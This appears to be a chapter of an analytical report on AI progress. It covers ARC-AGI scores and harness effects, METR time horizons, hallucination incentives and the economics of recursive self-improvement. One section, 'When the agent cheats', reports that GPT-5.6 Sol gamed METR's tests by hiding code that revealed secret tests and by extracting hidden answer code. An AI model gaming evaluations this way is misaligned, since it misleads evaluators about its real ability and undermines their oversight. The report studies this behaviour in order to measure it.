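The early o3 shows the usual shape of the curve. In the cheaper run it made six attempts at each puzzle and scored 75.7%. In the more expensive one it made 1,024 attempts, used about 172 times the compute and scored 87.5%. If C is compute as a multiple of the cheaper run, the line through these two points is

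S = 75.7 + 5.3 × log₁₀(C)

This is a straight line on a logarithmic cost axis, so each further 5.3 points takes ten times as much compute, as in the handwriting example. If the line continued, a score of 98% would take about 16,000 times the compute of the cheaper run. ARC Prize's cost estimates have varied, but its figure of $4,500 a puzzle for the expensive run implies about $26 for the cheaper one, and so more than $400,000 a puzzle for 98%. Two points can't establish a law, and no straight line can continue past 100%. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for 52 cents a puzzle 14 months later, so better models evidently helped far more than giving the same model longer to think would have.

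In January 2025 Toby Ord applied his complaint about logarithmic cost axes to charts of inference compute as well. That October, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he asked how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself and how much from the longer reasoning it made possible. He compared the slopes in OpenAI's published charts for o1 on a mathematics contest:

- 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%.
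- 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. He reasoned that pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning may give it a single score after thousands of tokens. If most of the gains come from longer reasoning, companies must pay for them again with every customer question. He also thought the fast early growth couldn't last, because companies could cheaply increase reinforcement learning tenfold while it was a small part of the training budget, but not once it cost as much as pretraining.

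One reply is that the slopes measured on a single early model can change. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to compare training recipes. It found that performance rises along an S-shaped curve to a ceiling, and that some recipes have higher ceilings or approach them with less compute. Better recipes would therefore improve the returns that Ord measured, although a ceiling supports his doubts about any one recipe. The other reply is that inference gets cheaper. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

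ARC scores rose faster in the year after Ord's analysis than one would have expected from his slopes. But the companies don't publish how much reinforcement learning they did, so outsiders can't tell whether better training methods or much larger budgets made up for the poor returns.

### Games, harnesses and the 99.9% score

In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets no instructions and has to discover by experiment what each control does and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores players by the number of actions they take to complete each level, compared with a human baseline, so a player who finishes after many unnecessary actions gets little credit. A score therefore isn't the percentage of games solved. People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

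A language model needs a harness to play a game. This software shows the model each frame, passes on its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the harness matters. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

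OpenAI's staff changed both settings. Their harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, which they call compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Part of the early failure on ARC-AGI-3 therefore came from settings that discarded the model's earlier reasoning and messages.

ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra under both conditions. Its Standard harness treats every company's model alike and lets the model keep notes of its own choosing. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks:

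| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

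The fair comparison between Astra and Sol uses the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a very large gain. News reports widely compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Astra got the higher score in a different harness, the Provider Adapter. TNW also notes that Astra with reasoning turned off in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

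Unlike in the o3 results, the run at maximum effort was the cheapest with both harnesses. More thinking can save money on long tasks, presumably because a model that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves and fewer repeated attempts to understand the game.

In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of actions even after machines could finish the games. People are still much cheaper, though. ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $18 per game, including the bonus for finishing, so the 99.9% run's cost of $18,817 would have covered over 1,000 human attempts.

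### Whether developers trained for the test

Some of the rise probably came from training aimed at these puzzles. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the early o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but it gave o3 practice that GPT-4o may not have had. In ARC Prize's 2024 contest, one team trained a model with only 8 billion parameters on large numbers of similar puzzles and solved 53.5% of the hidden ones. In late 2025, ARC Prize's staff noticed that a version of Google's Gemini 3 referred to the puzzles' colours correctly, although the prompt gave only numbers. This suggests that its training data included a lot of ARC material.

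Scores also fell almost to zero with each new version. Models that could solve most of ARC-AGI-2 in March 2026 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. If their training had given them intelligence as Chollet defines it, they should have kept more of their ability when the format changed. The harness explains some of that drop, but Sol still scored only 38.3% on the public games once it could remember its reasoning.

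Targeted training can't easily explain all of the progress. The test puzzles were unpublished and each has its own rule, so practice had to teach something more general than the answers. The price of a given score also kept falling after developers had had years to study the format. Spending more did buy skill at this type of puzzle, though, so the scores are weaker evidence about intelligence in Chollet's sense than he intended.

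### From exam questions to open problems

Research mathematics is a more useful target than coloured-grid puzzles. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of difficult unpublished problems whose answers a computer can check. Problems in its hardest section, Tier 4, might take a specialist days or weeks. When Epoch AI launched the section with 50 problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Epoch AI had by then corrected errors and cut the set to 43 problems, so the two percentages aren't exactly comparable, but these changes can't plausibly explain most of the rise.

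OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has the questions and solutions for many of the problems. Epoch AI withheld 20 of the original Tier 4 problems from OpenAI as a check. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of those 20 but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had. If it had memorised answers, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. The check covers only one earlier model, and it doesn't rule out training on similar problems.

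Every FrontierMath question has an answer that somebody already knows, but FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 open problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Models solved only two of them on a fixed budget. Because this result includes the failures, it is a better guide to what money buys in research than a list of successes. A 3% success rate can still be worth paying for, since nobody had solved any of these problems before. But it shows that a nearly perfect score on Tier 4 did not mean models could do most research mathematics.

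The Riemann hypothesis, a much more famous open problem, was solved in November 2026. Armstrong and Sotala had used it as their example of a problem that needs insight. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had asked Claude to try to solve it. Claude failed but found a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis describes. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

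The next day, two organisations that look after Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof was correct and proved the right statement, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They certified only the proof of the classical hypothesis, not the broader version that Alpöge also claims. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but the checking programs would reject a false proof whoever wrote it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

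Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how the mathematician, Alpöge, and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier area of mathematics. One of Stepanov's techniques doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end and admits he is not yet an expert in them.

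This is the strongest evidence in the seven cases that compute can help supply an insight rather than only carry out an existing method. It doesn't show that compute can supply one on demand, because a mathematician chose the approach, Anthropic has not said what the work cost, and nobody outside the company knows how many other famous problems its models have failed to solve.

### A new method, then fast returns

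Both sides of the argument about resources were partly right. Chollet was right that larger pretraining runs alone would not solve his puzzles at any affordable cost, and companies that kept spending were right that the puzzles would soon be solved. Progress came after developers changed their method and taught models to reason by trial and error. Whether that method counts as new depends on whose forecast is being tested. The scaling laws of 2020 described only pretraining, but in 2019 Sutton had named search and learning as the methods to scale up, and AlphaGo Zero had already combined them.

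Once the method worked, money produced results quickly. Within two years of the o1 preview, models scored close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4. The companies already had the chips, pretrained models and engineers to apply the method at large scale almost immediately, whereas a small laboratory with the same idea in 2015 could have done little with it. Large resources shortened the wait between discovery and results, but no one could have predicted when the discovery would come from the ARC scores before late 2024.

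The method also depends on checking attempts automatically. Grid puzzles have one right answer, games show when a level is complete, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. ARC Prize cautions that even its interactive games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A developer who wants a model to write a good business plan has no program that can grade ten thousand attempts overnight. Finding out which plan was best may take years, and extra compute does little to shorten the wait.

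## Making AI systems reliable

An AI system can often do a task once long before it can do it reliably. Sometimes one success is enough, as with a proof written in Lean, where a program checks each attempt and rejects failures at almost no cost. But if a company lets software pay its invoices unsupervised, 99% accuracy still means ten wrong payments in every thousand. If the company has to pay someone to check all thousand to find those ten, it saves little.

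### How METR measures time horizons

Much of the evidence on reliability comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI agents. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps. METR reports each agent's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

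1. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and METR scores the attempts automatically.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success, P, on a task that takes a person time t.

The curve is

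P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the time at which (t/h)^β equals a quarter. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in early 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours but the 80% horizon was only 3 hours 6 minutes.

Horizons have grown fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March it corrected an error in its calculations,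 and more recent accounts put the doubling time at about four months.

The newest values are also the least certain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Lee points out that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

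Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models was easier to achieve than it looks on METR's chart, and the later doublings were harder.

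METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. The title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on tasks that a program can check was still exponential, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

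### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that one failed step ruins the whole task, and that the chance of failing is the same for every minute of human work. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

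Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the horizon at any other success rate q, set P equal to q and solve for t:

t = h × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

On this model, an agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, or two working days, would complete 80% of tasks that take about 5.2 hours (16 × 0.322) and 99% of tasks that take about 14 minutes (16 × 0.0145).

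The table compares the model's predictions with METR's measurements. The first three rows use METR's original set of tasks, and the last row uses the larger set.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
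| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 5 h 9 min |

The prediction is too optimistic every time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the difference is within the measurement error, but for Opus 4.5 the prediction is more than three times too long. The model fits people even worse. They had about a 50% success rate at an hour and a half and were still above 20% at 12 hours, when a constant failure rate would leave them at 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% for that figure, which understates the misfit.)

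In February 2026 Ord changed his mind because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve with one more parameter:

P(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the scale of the curve, and k describes how the failure rate changes as a task goes on. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that agents do better on long tasks than his first model implied and worse on short ones. With k at 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 80% horizon is 2 hours 25 minutes, which is closer to the value for Mythos Preview. The 99% horizon is 50 seconds, compared with 14 minutes if the failure rate were constant.

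Nobody has good enough data to choose between those two figures. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. A tester needs 299 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent's success rate is above 99%, and proving that driverless cars are safe is slow for the same reason.

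### Attempts that fail together

The curve also can't show why agents fail at long tasks. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest. It completes 72% of one-hour tasks overall. If it had the same constant failure rate on every task, it would complete 4% of ten-hour tasks, but it completes 25%, nearly all of the easier kind. Its failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each kind. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can never rule out that such a mix of tasks causes the apparent fall.

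Zhao cites a finding that when METR ran the same task several times, every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60%. He used such agreement to estimate how failure rates change within a task. For five leading models in METR's original data, he found signs that the rate rises, the opposite of Ord's conclusion. But this result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in the newer data it also depends on how METR obtained the human times.

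Because runs tend to agree, trying again helps less than one might hope. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose that it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks and that a program can recognise a correct result. Five attempts then raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 66%. If each attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would raise the rate to 97%. Using more inference compute for repeated attempts can improve reliability on tasks the model sometimes gets right, but not on the third it always fails.

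### When the agent cheats

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on what counts as success. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, and it detected more of this from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol submitted intermediate work with code hidden in it that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

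| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. METR normally counts cheating as failure but considered none of the three values robust. Counting cheating as failure is right for someone who wants working software, but it may underestimate ability, because an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not existed. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several long tasks.

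Undetected cheating would make even the lowest estimate too high. METR says the observed rate of cheating can also depend on how it words the instructions. It thought Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. That is a sensible judgement, but a result that evaluators need the trend to interpret can't independently confirm the trend. METR's September summary for Claude Opus 5.5 drew on five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model (METR (2026) calls the evaluation preliminary).

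More capable models may find more loopholes. Developers can close only the ones they discover, just as KataGo's developers trained it against known attacks.

### False statements and the reward for guessing

Language models also state falsehoods with confidence, which people often call hallucination. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest models were generally the least truthful, because they had learned more of what people write, including the mistakes. Training after pretraining later reversed much of this effect. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions after pretraining, but much better after further training on human feedback.

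A model can make fewer false statements either by knowing more or by admitting more often that it doesn't know. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, allows the two to be separated. These are OpenAI's results without web search:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 63% | 37% | Under 1% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
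| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run, knew far more than GPT-4o, and nearly all of its improvement came from that knowledge. It still almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini knew slightly less than o4-mini and would rank below it on accuracy alone, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers because it declined about half the questions.

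Google's Gemini models later improved in a similar way on a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 88% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced this to 50% while answering about as many questions correctly.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models guess so often. In pretraining, a model can learn spelling or grammar from patterns, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

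The second part is about scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance is worth nothing, so developers who train for high scores produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold c, and deducting c/(1 − c) points for each error. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points. A guess that has probability p of being right is worth

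p − 3 × (1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above 0.75.

This would remove the incentive to guess, but a model also has to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models systematically overestimate this likelihood, especially on rare subjects. It adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, so changing the benchmarks would not remove every reward for guessing. The results for GPT-5-thinking-mini do show that developers can get a model to decline far more often without making it larger. Declining is safer than giving a wrong answer, but it still fails a user who needed the answer.

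### Whether reliability is only a delay

People who expect rapid progress can reply that reliability is also improving exponentially. In METR's 2025 data, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks" attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

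On this view, unreliability only delays the useful product. With Ord's constant failure rate, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does, or two years later if each doubling takes four months. If k is 0.6, the delay is about ten doublings, or nearly three and a half years. Both delays are short compared with the errors in most forecasts for driverless cars. But these estimates hold only if the curve keeps its shape up to 99%, where nobody has measured it, and the doublings continue.

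They also assume that METR's tasks resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges, including that few of the tasks penalize a single mistake. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, in the company's own research, its agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly three or four hours, whereas METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was already 11.3 hours in June.

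Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. The longer record is less clear. OpenAI's gains since March imply a doubling time of about seven and a half months if the failure rate is constant, but about four and a half months, close to METR's trend, if k is 0.6. The horizon on real work is well below the benchmark on either calculation, but its estimated growth rate depends on the assumed curve, which researchers still dispute.

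Reliability therefore supports the improvement reading of the resource assumption and partly supports the rate reading. Horizons at 50% and 80% have grown steadily on software tasks, but METR plots them against release dates, so its chart doesn't show how much reliability a given increase in spending buys. The evidence on cost depends on whether someone checks the work. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, even though the agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Unreliable help therefore seems able to be worth a lot to an expert who notices the failures. For unchecked systems, there is still no measured 99% horizon from which to estimate a cost or a date.

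## Research effort in computer chips and in AI

Kurzweil's equations assume that a given amount of calculation always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people know. The chip industry is a good place to test this because there are long records of what companies spent on research and how much their chips improved. The same test matters for AI, where the systems now do part of the research.

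### An equation for research

Economists who study growth use a more general equation than Kurzweil's:

dA/dt = c·N^λ·A^φ

A is the level of a technology, N is the research effort put into it, and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes the effect of adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next step. If φ is 1, the same effort brings the same percentage improvement every year. If φ is 0, the same effort adds a fixed amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks as the total grows.

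Kurzweil's equation for knowledge was dW/dt = c₁·c₂·N·W, which is the special case where λ and φ are both 1. (His N covers all the resources that people deploy for computation, not just research.) Dividing the general equation by A gives the growth rate:

g = c·N^λ·A^(φ−1)

In Kurzweil's case this reduces to a constant times N, so research productivity, the growth rate divided by the effort, never changes.

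### Moore's law at 18 times the effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with progress in several industries, including computer chips. It measured effort by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose about 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. If Kurzweil's exponents were right, 18 times the effort should have shortened the doubling time to six weeks.

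The figures also give an estimate of φ. An 18-fold rise over 43 years is growth of ln(18)/43, or about 6.7% a year, and a doubling every two years is about 35% a year. For g to stay constant, the extra effort has to cancel the extra difficulty exactly, so λ times the growth of N must equal (1 − φ) times g. With λ = 1,

φ = 1 − 6.7/35 ≈ 0.8

The small difference between this and Kurzweil's value of 1 has a large effect over 43 years. Each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before, which adds up to the 18-fold increase over 21 doublings. Progress stayed steady because companies kept spending more on it. If they had held research effort constant, each doubling would have taken about 14% longer than the last, and after five doublings the wait would have grown from two years to almost four.

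The data determine only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which economists call the return to research, r, so the estimate of φ depends on the value assumed for λ. With λ = 0.5, φ would be about 0.9. For chips r is 35/6.7, or about 5.2, so each percentage point of growth in research effort supported about five points of growth in chip density.

If research effort grows at a steady rate and φ is below 1, Kurzweil's curve loses its upward bend. Growth settles at r times the growth rate of effort, so progress becomes an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time. This change would mainly delay his later milestones.

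### Harder ideas or worse research

Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity everywhere they looked and concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) argues that people may instead have become worse at finding them. Academic scientists compete for citations and, according to some studies, spend nearly half their time applying for grants. This explanation doesn't fit chips very well, because companies did much of the chip research and had strong commercial reasons to cut waste.

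The article's better objection is that a single measure can exaggerate the problem. Progressive rock yields fewer new ideas than it did in the 1970s, but musicians have moved on to other genres. Similarly, fitting more transistors on a chip may be getting harder while engineers improve computing in other ways, such as stacking transistors in layers or writing more efficient software. Kurzweil makes the same argument when he says that a new technology replaces each exhausted one. This is a fair reason not to apply φ = 0.8 to computing as a whole. However, the chip figures already include many changes of design and manufacturing method, and the required effort still rose.

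Weaker evidence suggests that AI research is getting harder too. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* covers 5,186 papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences and 1,422 prominent preprints. The average numbers of co-authors and references per paper rose between 1983 and 2023, as would be expected if each advance required more background knowledge. A reader objected that changes in academic customs could explain the rise instead. The author agreed that this was possible and said the evidence should shift beliefs only slightly. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at spending and concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, with each unit of progress costing more than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

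*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even as improvements get harder, if the amount of work that people and machines can do grows faster than the amount each improvement needs.

### The feedback loop in AI research

AI can supply that extra work. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute, and those models then help researchers find the next algorithms. Research effort therefore depends partly on A, which here means algorithmic efficiency.

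Suppose that AI did all the research and that effort grew in proportion to A. Replacing N with A in the equation gives

dA/dt = c·A^(λ+φ)

Growth now accelerates whenever λ + φ is above 1, which is the same as r being above 1. A φ of 0.8 with λ = 1 would easily meet this condition, even though each improvement would be harder than the last. Runaway growth could therefore still happen even though ideas get harder to find, which is one of Thorstad's reasons for doubting it. It depends on how fast they get harder to find compared with how fast AI adds research effort.

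At present AI does only part of the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They multiply three quantities to get the strength of the loop, which must be above 1:

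strength = r × a × b

Here a is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and b is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They estimate b at 6.5 from the historical relation between compute and index scores. So a has to be above 1/6.5, which means each point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

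They estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or roughly 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56.

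For example, if researchers double algorithmic efficiency, the next model gains 4.5 points. At 9% per point, its help raises research effort by about 48%. But with r = 1, the next doubling takes twice the effort, so progress slows unless people and extra compute make up the difference.

The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. r is just as uncertain, because published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. In the table, research effort triples each year and only the rate of algorithmic progress varies.

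| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With a tenfold gain, Epoch AI's best guess, the loop would already be self-sustaining at 9% a point. That may be too generous, because companies have also started putting far more AI labour into research, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

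The technology writer Ramez Naam puts the shortfall much higher. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he says the loop would have to become roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength links to the same economic model. If the other two factors are unchanged, his range implies that AI's improvement over those 16 points raised research effort by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6, not 4. He relies on OpenAI's figures for its agents' success at real research tasks, and in September he saw no sign that progress was accelerating. He acknowledged that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

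### Whether experiments set the pace

AI researchers need compute because they have to train models to find out whether their ideas work. Suppose a laboratory spends half its research budget on labour and half on experiments, and AI then multiplies the labour by 100. If labour can fully replace experiments, for instance because careful analysis shows which ones to skip, the laboratory could get about 50 times as much research done. If every idea needs its own experiment and the laboratory was already using all its compute, it would get no more done.

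Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour can replace compute in AI research. Labour seemed able to replace compute quite easily when they counted all research compute alike, but labour and compute seemed to be needed together when they allowed for the growing amount of compute needed for an experiment on a leading model. With only four companies and incomplete records, they couldn't tell which method was right.

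A small contest gives more direct evidence of a limit. Contributors try to shorten the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and their labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR test in which AI agents found the first improvements more cheaply than people but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about larger projects. If the pattern is general, a laboratory can't replace human researchers just by running its agents for longer.

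AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI agents reduce one of them to almost nothing, the run still needs half as much compute as before. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down again, unless the agents learned to improve the other process too.

### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

Many algorithms help more in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer. In a runaway loop driven by software alone, algorithms would improve much faster than companies could add compute, so new algorithms couldn't benefit from ever larger runs. An estimate of r from years when compute grew quickly would then be too high.

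Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the error is small. His argument, with invented numbers, concerns how a company would measure its progress:

1. In 2025 it trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP.
2. In 2026 it trains a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
3. It estimates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient.
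4. For a fair test it should train the new algorithms with only 10^25 FLOP. If the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

The company repeats the comparison every year, so each new algorithm gets credit for only one year's growth in compute. Comparing a 2017 algorithm with its performance at 2023 scale would produce a much larger error.

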